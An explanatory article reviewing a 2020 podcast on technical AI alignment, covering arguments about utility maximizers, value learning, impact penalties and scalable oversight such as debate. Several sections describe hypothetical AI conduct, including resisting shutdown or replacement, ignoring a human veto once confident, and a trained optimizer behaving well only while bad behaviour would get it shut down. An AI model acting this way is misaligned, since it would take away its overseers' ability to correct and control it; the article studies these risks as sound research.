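# Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah's 2020 podcast review of technical AI alignment

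## The episode and the argument for AI risk it begins with

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* is a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, released on 15 April 2020, in which the researchers Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah review two years of work in that field. It runs for about two hours and twenty minutes. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The host, Lucas Perry, had interviewed Shah alone about a year earlier and wanted an update.

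Shlegeris, a former software engineer, was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on AI safety. Shah was in the sixth year of a PhD at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and published the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research. Shlegeris has worked since mid-2021 at Redwood Research, an AI safety and security nonprofit whose *Buck Shlegeris* page lists him as chief executive. Shah went to Google DeepMind. In an interview released in June 2026, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours introduced him as DeepMind's head of artificial general intelligence (AGI) alignment and safety.

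The conversation follows the order of Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a long post on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and debate. Shah chose from roughly 500 articles and linked to more than 300. The post says little about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) or assured autonomy, because Shah had not followed them closely enough to summarize them well. Papers that mainly improved results on some metric got a brief link or nothing. Shah tried to describe each position in terms its holders would accept, and put personal opinions in italics. Those opinions were more prominent on the podcast, where Shlegeris could dispute them. FLI edited the published transcript for style and clarity, and Perry inserted a few later clarifications on Shah's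 behalf.

### What the two speakers mean by alignment

Shah usually uses "alignment" to mean *intent alignment*, in which the AI system is trying to do what its users want. The system still counts as aligned if it makes mistakes or doesn't know how best to help.

Shlegeris argued that powerful AI will be a big deal one way or another, but that people may not know how to apply it reliably to the problems they care about, and so by default may use it in ways that end very badly. On this view, alignment research looks for ways to build systems that people can use for valuable tasks and that will reliably pursue those tasks instead of something dangerous. The two definitions are similar in practice, since Shlegeris was happy to focus on intent alignment. He cited alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea that an AI system that kills everyone through incompetence is a problem for capabilities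 researchers.

Two styles of research come up throughout the episode. *Prosaic alignment* means aligning AI built with existing machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. What the speakers call "agency and optimization" is usually called *agent foundations*. It is mathematical and conceptual research, associated with MIRI, on what agents, optimization and rational choice are. The episode's opening argument belongs to this more theoretical tradition.

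### The traditional argument

Shah began with optimization. A system that searches hard for the best score on some measure tends to find extreme solutions that are difficult to foresee, and tests on weaker systems may give no warning of them. The next step in the argument is an attempt to show what a very strong optimizer would be like.

The argument's first premise is that powerful AI will be coherent, meaning that nobody can exploit inconsistencies in its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. A trader can take it through the same three swaps again and again, collecting a cent each time. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss. A powerful system would presumably not let others drain its resources this way.

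The next premise is that coherent agents maximize expected utility. This rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s (the VNM theorem). It concerns lotteries, which yield outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a paper on how language models make choices, tests models against the theorem's four axioms:

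- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- Continuity: a lottery that ranks between a better one and a worse one is exactly as good as some mixture of those two.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which option the agent prefers.

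An agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it gave each outcome a number $u(x_i)$ and chose the lottery with the highest average, $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$. If it assigns 1 to a trip to Japan, 0 to staying home and 0.6 to a weekend by the sea, it will choose the weekend over a 50% chance of Japan (staying home otherwise), but it will choose a 70% chance of Japan over the weekend.

The next premise is that expected utility maximizers will seek power and resist shutdown, almost whatever their goal. A system can't achieve anything once it is switched off, and money, influence and computing power help with nearly everything. Researchers call these aims convergent instrumental subgoals. If the system's goal differs from what people want, people will try to correct the system or turn it off, and it will try to stop them. Shah commented that you ideally don't want to be fighting a superintelligent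 AI system.

### Where the argument breaks

The problem is the step from "it maximizes expected utility" to "it seeks power". The theorem places no limit on what the outcomes are. A system acting in the real world is in effect choosing among whole histories of the universe, and a utility function can assign any numbers to those histories. For any behavior, some utility function gives 1 to every history in which the system behaves exactly that way and 0 to every other. The behavior maximizes expected utility under that function because it is certain to score 1, the maximum.

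Shah's example was a robot that does nothing but twitch forever. Some utility function over histories makes each twitch the best possible move at that moment. If somebody smashes the robot with a hammer, another utility function makes breaking down at that moment optimal. The robot gathers no resources and does not dodge the hammer, yet it satisfies the definition as well as a robot that seized power would. Shlegeris imagined walking home from work every day by a very inefficient route. An observer cannot tell whether he is bad at planning or just likes that route, and any sequence of actions is optimal under some utility function.

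So calling a system a utility maximizer doesn't help predict what it will do. The obvious way to repair the argument is to assume that real systems will maximize *simple* utility functions, such as ones about money or paperclips, for which power is useful. Shah called that a pretty strong assumption and said it needs a justification that the VNM theorem doesn't provide.

Others had already tried to repair the argument, and *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* collects several attempts. Some writers restricted the class of utility functions so that the claim would not be empty. Others dropped the theorem and argued that optimization processes in general tend to produce goal-directed agents. One line of work used Markov decision processes, simple mathematical models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and gave the agent a random utility function. The results suggested that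 such agents tend to seek control over their future. This argument is better than the original because it concerns what is typical in a defined class of goals, so a single counterexample like a twitching robot does not refute it. It still leaves open whether training gives real systems goals that resemble random draws from that class.

The earlier step, from being unexploitable to maximizing expected utility, also has a gap, at the completeness axiom. An agent might be unable to rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, yet not be indifferent between them, since a small raise in Paris would not make it prefer Paris. Such an agent could trade Paris with the raise for Rome, then Rome for Paris without the raise, and end up worse off than it began. It can avoid that loss by never accepting an option it ranks below one it has already given up, even though no single utility function represents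 its preferences.

### What the speakers kept

Shlegeris objected early on that Shah was setting up the argument in order to knock it down, and that this made the early case for AI safety sound worse than it was. His impression was that the early arguments were pretty good overall, and he said anyone who disagreed should argue the point explicitly. Shah answered that people probably had good private reasons for worry, but that what they wrote down was often not good. He thought the MIRI text *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* was good and another, *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard and Where to Start*, was misleading. Shlegeris more or less accepted the distinction. He added that people like himself, who read the forum LessWrong around 2012, had picked up "a lot of really stupid beliefs", but he did not blame the field's best thinkers for this.

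Shlegeris said he had been wrong to find the leap from rationality to power seeking persuasive, and Shah accepted it for half a year before writing a post against it.

They both still accept a simpler, informal argument. A program like Google Maps is good at the one thing its designers built it for. But to run a company or make policy, a system has to keep learning about the world and apply what it learns to new problems, and nobody knows how to build such a system except by giving it goals. Useful AI will therefore probably pursue goals, and if those goals are wrong, the earlier worries about AI seeking power and resisting shutdown apply again. The review describes one serious rival view, Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialized systems divide the work and no single agent pursues one overall goal. Critics reply that integrated agents trained end to end will eventually outperform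 such a collection.

Shlegeris added that machine learning may produce an agent even when developers want only a tool, because training searches through an enormous number of possible programs, and the ones that do well on hard tasks may be agents internally. A trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal is called a *mesa-optimizer*. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts a network little by little to improve its score on an objective the developers chose. If the resulting network does its own optimizing, its goal only has to produce good behavior in the situations that came up in training. A system whose goal was to gain influence could behave well for as long as bad behavior would get it shut down.

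Alignment then divides into two problems. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches what people want. *Inner alignment* means that the trained system's goal matches the training objective. A system trained on a flawless objective could still end up with a different goal.

According to the review, the AI safety community generally accepts a still more modest argument. Superhuman agents would not be obliged to treat humans well, just as humans are not obliged to treat gorillas well. People should want a good technical reason to expect good treatment, and they do not have one. This argument does not assume that the agents are coherent or have a utility function, but it does not show how likely a disaster is.

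### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

In 2020 all this concerned hypothetical machines. Researchers can now give a language model thousands of choices and check whether a utility function fits its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that models' independently sampled preferences are surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. They concluded that value systems had already emerged in AI.

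Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement and then tested whether the preferences affect the models' behavior. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility score to each outcome. The scores predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The researchers then gave the same models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the entries blind.

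Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models were capable of doing better. When the prompt urged them to make an effort, their work beat work from the same prompt without the urging 76.8% of the time.

This is close to an experimental version of Shah's objection. A utility function described the models' choices very well but did not predict how hard they would work for what it ranked highly. A line about a sponsor may be a weak incentive that models treat as irrelevant, though they did not ignore such lines altogether, since quality fell when the sponsor's cause was harmful. That drop may owe more to training than to any weighing of outcomes, because developers had probably trained the models to avoid those causes.

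Whether one utility function fits even the choices depends on how strict the test is. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, then whenever it picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every case. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than one.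 The number needed varied a great deal; for the car dilemmas, it was effectively one for Gemma 4 31B and almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

Cycles also appeared in the factual comparisons, so conflicting values do not fully explain them. The result does not contradict Zhou and Ackerman's, since a single ranking can correctly predict the winner of most pairs without matching the frequencies. Other tests fall in between. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reported transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000 for models' choices among financial portfolios, while *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found no model whose moral choices fit a transitive pattern in all 12 sets of test cases. The best model, GPT-5.2, matched a single ranking of moral principles in 10 sets.

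Completeness is harder to test this way, because an experiment that requires an answer every time records a preference whether or not the model has one. Chawla and colleagues note that models frequently refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or say they are picking at random.

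## Formal accounts of human values, agency and impact

Alignment researchers have used utility functions to describe people as well as machines. If an AI system could work out a person's utility function, developers could have the system maximize it. Perry asked whether the field would keep modeling human preferences this way, and how much the model reflects real preferences. Shlegeris called the idea "really dumb and bad". He had expected Shah to disagree, but Shah mostly agreed.

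### Ambitious value learning and specification learning

Neither Shlegeris nor Shah objected to a system that learns a utility function over movies to recommend them, and Shlegeris could imagine an AI receptionist working the same way. They doubted *ambitious value learning*, which means inferring one utility function that captures what humans value, for an AI to act on at large scale. Such a function would have to get population ethics right (how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people). It would also have to handle infinite amounts of value, and tiny chances of enormous payoffs that could outweigh everything else. Shah was pessimistic about any scheme that needs all this settled before human-level AI arrives.

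Shah uses the term *specification learning* for teaching an AI what people want in a particular task. He had earlier called it narrow value learning, a term he never liked. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from their behavior. Other techniques learn from stated preferences or corrections, or treat the reward a developer wrote as evidence of what the developer meant.

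Shlegeris guessed that when AI reaches human level, it will be about as good as people are at learning someone's preferences. He thought a music nerd who spent a week on his Spotify history could probably recommend bands he would like. He was far less hopeful that a philosopher who talked to him for a week could then answer hard questions about his preferences, especially if the philosopher weren't human. He still wanted people to research value learning, since much of the engineering for music recommendations would carry over to the more ambitious version if that turned out to be possible.

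### Why behavior does not reveal values

The post *What is ambitious value learning?* introduces a series mostly about whether the idea could work given infinite computing power and data. Even then, people's mistakes pose a problem, because an AI that watches people has to infer both what they want and the procedure they use to turn wants into actions, which researchers call a planner.

Suppose a person always picks tea over coffee. They might value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and choose whatever scores highest, or they might value tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and be perfectly irrational, choosing whatever scores lowest. Both accounts predict the same choices, but an AI that accepted the second and set out to maximize the person's utility would serve coffee.

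Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A planner $p$ produces behavior $p(R)$ when the person's values are $R$, and the reversed planner $-p$ is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so reversing both the planner and the values leaves the behavior unchanged. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation.

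Other absurd accounts also fit the person's behavior. One has a planner that ignores values and does what the person does, so it is compatible with any values. In another, whatever the person does is best by their own values, just as the utility function made twitching optimal for Shah's robot.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help either. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The absurd accounts are among the simplest by this measure, because they need little beyond a description of the behavior itself. A sensible account of somebody's goals and biases is longer, and its reversed version is about the same length, since it adds little more than two minus signs. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, because it depends on choosing a "reasonable"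 programming language and nobody has settled what counts as one.

In the episode, Shah gave the reversed planner as an example and, like Armstrong and Mindermann, compared the difficulty to the is-ought problem in philosophy. David Hume argued that no one can derive how things ought to be from facts about how they are without further assumptions. An AI's training data consists of "is" facts, whereas a utility function is supposed to specify how it should act in new situations. Perry asked whether access to the structure of the brain would change this. Shah said it wouldn't, because someone would still have to assume that, say, one neuron's firing is good and another's is bad. Everybody might accept such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree on who is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

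Shlegeris said that a good enough model of a person would predict that person very well, but if the model consisted of a planner and a utility function, the person might not want anyone to maximize that utility function. He thought attempts to build in the right assumptions by hand would probably fail, and Shah agreed. Shah compared them to image recognition, where engineers once specified by hand which features a program should look for. Neural networks that found their own features worked far better.

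### Doing without the utility function

The two alternatives Shlegeris saw were to convince everyone not to use AI for anything that requires understanding large-scale human preferences, or to rely on the AI's ability to predict people. He argued that any very powerful system will have an excellent model of human values in some form, because even a system whose goal is to make paperclips would need to understand people to manipulate them. Developers could then give it tasks that draw out this understanding, such as answering questions the way humans would. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, which trains AI on the answers of people who have AI help, is meant to do this.

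This approach still crosses from "is" to "ought", by assuming that whatever people say ought to happen is what ought to happen. Shah thought that assumption might be perfectly reasonable to build in. Shlegeris was keen on the approach as a starting point but saw problems with complicated decisions. Suppose an AI has to choose between two designs for a city. It can predict how people would answer questions about the plans, but they may not be able to tell from a plan what living in the city would be like. Their answers may also depend on how the questions are worded. An AI that searches for the plan people will be most enthusiastic about could therefore find a bad plan that sounds good when described.

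Shlegeris ended up fairly pessimistic about both routes. He doubted that the world would manage without AI that makes large-scale decisions, or that solving the full alignment problem was technically feasible. Shah was more hopeful. He argued that building AI systems that merely do what humans do now would not obviously require solving hard philosophy first. People and AI systems could work on the philosophy together later, in what William MacAskill and Toby Ord call the long reflection. Shlegeris replied that the argument did not make sense to him. Shah said he meant only that such systems are possible, not that anyone knows how to build them.

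A reader on LessWrong was "much more optimistic" about getting values from behavior. The reader argued that there is no true utility function to find, and that people talk about each other's goals because doing so lets them make useful rough predictions from little information. An AI could learn to do this as well as people can. The reader was slightly pessimistic about extending these everyday inferences into a utility function over histories of the universe, but slightly optimistic that an AI without such a function could reason about morality better than people do. The reader would judge the AI's reasoning by the qualities people already look for, such as careful deliberation and freedom from what they regard as bias.

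Shah at first asked where the extra moral knowledge would come from. After the reader explained, he said he completely agreed and could not see what in the episode contradicted it. He wrote that needing an assumption doesn't make the task hopeless, since nobody can deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming that the future resembles the past. He put the chance that approximating humans as expected utility maximizers would turn out okay, even though it isn't literally true, at roughly 10%. The reader admitted misreading the transcript but still thought the is-ought comparison was imperfect.

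### Would an uncertain AI accept correction?

Some researchers hope to make AI safer by having it be uncertain about human values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes CHAI's version of this idea, the assistance game, in which the AI's goal is to maximize a person's utility function, which it has to deduce from the person's behavior. If people try to change such a system, it should conclude that something about it is not serving them and let them change it. Shah offered this as the best case for ambitious value learning but said he was not very convinced by it.

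An AI that is unsure what its user wants can have a reason to defer to the user, but that reason can disappear as the AI learns more. Suppose a plan will be worth either 10 or −10 to the user, who can veto it but misjudges one plan in twenty. If the AI is 60% sure that the plan is good, going ahead regardless is worth 2 on average and leaving the decision to the user is worth 5.5, so it defers. Once it is 99% sure, going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring only 9.4, so it has a reason to ignore the veto. That would be fine if its confidence were justified, but a system with a wrong model of the human can become very sure of the wrong values. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* notes that value learning is fragile when that model is wrong.

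Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that has learned all it expects to learn from people has no further reason to defer to them. In Shlegeris's version, the AI thinks its developers will switch it off and install a system that infers values by a different method. The AI wants the world to match the human utility function as its own method estimates it. The new system would pursue something else, so the AI won't want to be replaced.

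Shah called this a good counterargument. He also said that he got confused thinking about what it means for an AI to value the final output of its own learning process. He suspected that the argument relied on some extra idea of how the AI chooses its actions. Shlegeris answered that he was just reading the algorithm literally. Shah agreed that an optimal agent playing the game over a long period would definitely prefer to keep itself in charge. He was uncertain about the rest and wanted to leave it to the future.

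### Embedded agency

In the standard mathematical model, an agent is outside the world it acts on. It assigns a probability to every possible state of its environment, updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. But real agents are part of the world. Shah gave the example that he can't have complete beliefs about the Earth, because the Earth contains him. A world made up of only an agent with 10 bits of memory and a box with 5 bits has 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, possible states. The agent's memory has only 1,024 possible states, so the agent can't hold even a separate label for each state of the world, let alone a probability. Researchers studying *embedded agency* are looking for a theory of agents that works under these conditions.

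This was a central part of MIRI's agenda, but Shlegeris declined to defend it. "I am a bad MIRI employee," he said. He had learned interesting things from Scott Garrabrant and others there, but did not quite see how their work would lead to good alignment strategies. Shah didn't either, and said he did not know MIRI's current ideas because it had largely stopped publishing.

As Shlegeris understands the case for studying embedded agency, anyone who wants to program an agent directly, with chosen properties, should not start from plainly false assumptions, and the standard picture assumes beliefs no real agent could have. He also said that when studying physics, he looks for the easiest question he can't answer and works on it until he can, hoping the practice will help with harder ones. Embedded agency may be such a question for people who want to understand superintelligent systems.

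He was more positive about the related project of understanding optimization. If researchers knew how to write an optimizer directly, they might not need mesa-optimizers, and the inner alignment problem might go away. Shah agreed that success would be great. But even defining optimization is difficult. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* mentions that purely mechanistic definitions tend to count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle.

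According to Shlegeris, MIRI's argument for optimism was that small groups have solved comparable problems before. For example, the foundations of mathematics may have looked just as hopeless before anyone formalized them. Shah replied that many similar efforts had probably failed without anyone hearing about them. This is a fair point, since a list of successes can't show how often such projects succeed. In a note added after the recording, Shah doubted that researchers would understand optimization well enough, and soon enough, to build something that rivals systems made the usual way.

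Technical research was MIRI's main focus from 2000 until about 2022, according to its December 2025 appeal for donations (MIRI, 2025). It now mainly warns the public and policymakers about superintelligence, and its governance team works on how governments could halt its development. It still supports "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its median budget projection for 2026 was $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, a category that covers most of the governance work. The agent foundations team seems to have separated from MIRI in 2024, since a reader commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) wished "the new Agent Foundations team" the best separately from MIRI. MIRI's 2026 updates include a news channel called AI StopWatch and a memo on China's willingness to coordinate on AI.

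This fits Shah's worry about timing, because companies kept building stronger systems by training neural networks without waiting for a theory of optimization. It does not show that the mathematics was a dead end.

### Penalizing impact

*Impact regularization* means penalizing an AI for large effects on the world, whatever its goal. It doesn't try to give the AI the right goal, only to stop a wrong one from causing a catastrophe. Victoria Krakovna, who works on such methods, wrote one version of the penalty in the comments under the transcript:

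$$\text{Impact}(s,a) = \left|\,E[V(s,a)] - E[V(s,\text{noop})]\,\right|$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is the action and "noop" means doing nothing. $V$ measures how well some goal can be achieved from then on, and $E$ is the average over possible outcomes. Ideally $V$ would reflect what humans want, but nobody can write that down, so practical methods use stand-ins, such as a set of random goals.

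Suppose an AI has to clear a company's unpaid invoices, and $V$ is the AI's ability to raise money. Doing nothing leaves $V$ at 5. Paying the invoices in the ordinary way raises it to 6, for an impact of 1. Taking control of the company's bank accounts first would raise it to 50, for an impact of 45. If the two plans score 10 and 12 on the task itself, subtracting the impact leaves 9 and −33, so the AI pays the invoices in the ordinary way. A plan that wrecked the accounts and lowered $V$ to 1 would have an impact of 4, because the formula counts losses as well as gains.

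Shah said research on impact measures had gone quite a bit further than people expected. The two main methods, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, had appeared only recently, and researchers had already brought them into a single framework. He did not think a system penalized for its impact could do something as drastic as stopping every rival AI project, but he thought it might still be able to run a company without grabbing resources and power.

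Shlegeris expected that, however impact was defined, an AI penalized for it would either find a way around the definition or become completely useless. He compared the approach to adding hand-made edge detectors to an image classifier to make it harder to fool. Shah accepted that an optimal agent could get around a penalty. But seizing power and carrying on with normal life seemed quite distinct to him in practice, and he would not be shocked if a method could tell them apart. Shlegeris thought developers might do about as well by asking people to rate how sketchy the AI's plans look and ruling out the worst.

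Shlegeris also objected that the methods require access to the AI's utility function or its model of the world. He argued that anyone who could read those out of a trained system would already have solved most of the harder problems and would no longer need the penalty. Shah agreed that all the existing algorithms assume such access, but did not agree that their proponents would plan to use them that way. He imagined telling a future system, perhaps in ordinary language, to pursue one thing without changing its ability to pursue others. Shlegeris thought developers would probably state goals in English and train with reinforcement learning, which is close to how they now build AI agents. Such an instruction would not give them access to what the system means by "ability", or make the system care about it. Shah acknowledged that researchers in this area had not thought much about inner alignment.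 By the end, he wondered whether he was any more optimistic than Shlegeris, or whether Shlegeris was just stating the same view more strongly.

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, replied in the comments and conceded nearly all of this. Turner knew of no good explanation of how the method would scale to AGI or how to get everyone to use low-impact systems. Turner's reason to continue was that the work improved understanding. It kept producing surprising experimental results and theory about why agents seek power, including the mathematics of agents with random goals that researchers had used to repair the traditional argument for AI risk. This answers the charge that the research is pointless but does not resolve Shlegeris's dilemma.

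In the comments, Shah also corrected his claim in the episode that, on the current definition, an agent with extremely good beliefs never gains or loses power. The claim is wrong if power means the average ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, because someone who burns down their house has fewer options afterward, even if they knew exactly what would follow. But if impact means a change in how good a person expects their own future to be, it does stay at zero for someone who foresees everything, because nothing can surprise them. Shah took this as a minor argument against impact penalties in general. Krakovna persuaded him to give it less weight, since a penalty is meant to limit what an AI does to other people, who do not foresee everything.

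### Impact compared with what?

Any measure of impact needs a baseline to compare the outcome with. Krakovna gave the example of a crowded bus on which one passenger steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. Comparing your state before and after the ride gives the total harm. To find the harm the first passenger caused, you have to compare the ride with one in which that passenger did nothing and the thief still took your wallet. An impact penalty should use the second comparison, because the first would penalize an AI for everything that goes wrong around it.

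Shah applied the rule to driving. If "doing nothing" means that the other drivers stop acting at this moment, the baseline is a road full of unconscious drivers, with crashes and a huge traffic jam. Compared with that baseline, every driver who carries on normally has an enormous impact on you. Shah suggested comparing what people do with what you expected them to do. Normal driving then has almost no impact, and the answer for the bus stays the same, since you don't expect a particular passenger to rob you.

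Krakovna agreed that comparing moment by moment had problems, and proposed a baseline in which the other driver never left the garage. Shah replied that the roads would then always be empty, so you would feel a constant impact from not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. This baseline can also lead to offsetting, in which an AI undoes the good it has done so that the world ends up as if it had never acted. Shah's own baseline depends on what a person expected, which may be hard to determine and may not be well defined. He offered it as a guide to what feels impactful and agreed that there was no clear way to write it in code. Krakovna considered it an open question whether any baseline could meet every sensible requirement.

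In 2020, Turner wrote about possibly changing research focus after finishing the PhD, in about two years. By October 2022 Turner was a postdoc at CHAI and, with Quintin Pope, had proposed a theory of human values that is not about penalties, though this change of topic doesn't settle whether penalties can work. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular situations. When a friend's smile feels rewarding, for instance, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke.

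## Training and supervising systems more able than people

If people train an AI by demonstrating a task, it learns to do the task about as well as they do. If they rate its attempts instead, it can become better than they are, because people can often recognize good work that they couldn't produce. But raters can't reward improvements they don't notice, and they may reward work that only looks good. Shah hoped that AI systems would eventually do things too advanced for people to demonstrate or evaluate in detail. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems *scalable oversight*.

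The speakers discussed iterated amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate. All three proposals are meant to approximate what people would conclude if they had a very long time to think. This seemed to Shah a clearer target than a person's true utility function.

### How the proposals work

*Iterated amplification* starts with a model that can answer simple questions and alternates between two steps. In the amplification step, a person breaks a harder question into simple ones, gives these to copies of the model and combines the answers. The result is better than the model could produce alone, but takes longer. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to predict the combined answers directly, which is faster but loses some quality. The person then uses the new model to work on still harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

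Some ways of improving a model cannot be repeated safely. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* gives the example of quantilization, which picks at random from the best $1/Q$ of the actions a model might take and raises the risk of disaster by at most a factor of $Q$. With $Q = 5$, an upper bound of 1% on that risk rises to 5% after one round, 25% after two and 125% after three, at which point it no longer limits the risk.

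In *recursive reward modeling*, people first train AI systems that help them judge simple work, then use those systems to judge harder work, and so on. Shah's example was an AI that designs a city. The helper systems might check traffic forecasts and budgets. A person could then rate whole plans without fully understanding why a plan is good, and use the ratings as a reward in training. Shlegeris preferred amplification because the AI itself learns how to break up a task, whereas in recursive reward modeling that job seemed to fall to people. Shah replied that developers could train an agent to do it, which Shlegeris called a really good point.

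In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If one side claims that a 300-page contract contains no penalty clause, the other can point to the clause, and the judge need only read that clause.

Shlegeris liked that developers get to choose the people who give the feedback. They could put recruits through a month-long course and keep the best half. He thought all three proposals were better than he had expected anyone to come up with, but he wasn't very optimistic that any of them would work.

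### Can people split up any task?

The proposals depend on the *factored cognition hypothesis*, the claim that any task we care about can be split into a tree of subtasks small enough for a person to do in a short time. If every question leads to ten subquestions, six levels of splitting produce a million tasks, which would take one person about 19 years of non-stop work at ten minutes each. Training never carries out the whole tree. Amplification checks individual points in it, where someone combines a few answers to subquestions. Debate follows a single path, because at each level the two sides argue about the subquestion they most disagree on, and after six steps they reach one ten-minute task.

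When Shlegeris explained this to audiences with computer science backgrounds, they almost always doubted that thought could be split up this way. Shah doubted it too at first, but he became more hopeful when he realized that the subtasks need not be the obvious parts of a job. For someone running a company, for example, the first subquestion could be what a chief executive should think about. The tree of subquestions can also be larger than everyone on Earth could work through together, which leaves plenty of room for questions about how to approach the problem.

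Shah also gave what he considered a key intuition against the hypothesis. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could answer very hard problems as soon as he heard them. When asked how, he would say only that the answer had to be a continued fraction, and that he had then asked himself which one. This doesn't sound like a chain of ten-minute tasks. In response, Shah suggested that a big enough tree could try many possibilities, or could discover intuitions that work and rely on them simply because they work.

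Shlegeris objected that an enormous search doesn't count. Distillation has to turn the tree's work into something a neural network can do quickly. That is possible if the tree is huge only because it is inefficient, but not if the problem requires trying an exponential number of options. This rules out searching through search strategies. Shah agreed, but pointed out that if someone can solve a problem almost instantly, a more efficient method must exist. It was an open question whether distillation would find it.

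Shlegeris gave factored cognition a 30 to 50% chance of basically working out. Shah called that perfectly reasonable and said that after a day's thought he might settle anywhere between 20 and 80%. Both wanted more research. Ought, a nonprofit, was the main organization testing the hypothesis, and Shlegeris wished that teams of four would build competitors to it. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* predicted informative results within a year, but Ought later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant.

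Large teams of AI agents now do work that looks like factored cognition. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents directed by its staff had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. This shows that AI systems can divide up a very large intellectual task. But the human proof is about 15,000 pages long, so each agent handled far more than a person could in ten minutes. The agents also had advantages that are missing from the tasks the hypothesis concerns, because mathematicians had already found the argument and divided it into lemmas, and a proof checker could test every piece.

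### What debate experiments have found

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate helped in earlier studies when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This is a problem because a supervisor of very capable AI may have all the relevant information but not understand it.

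Their own experiments tested 507 human judges on unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change.

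The improvement is modest. Guessing would give 50%, and the two groups ended only nine points apart because the comparison group began ten points higher. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, did better, at 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The reliability of AI judges matters because training can require far more judgments than people have time to make.

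Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a partial explanation. They had one model solve programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over using the solver alone in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

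Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. So this success is not evidence that debaters can lead a judge through a deep tree of arguments, as debate would need to on tasks far beyond the judge's ability. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

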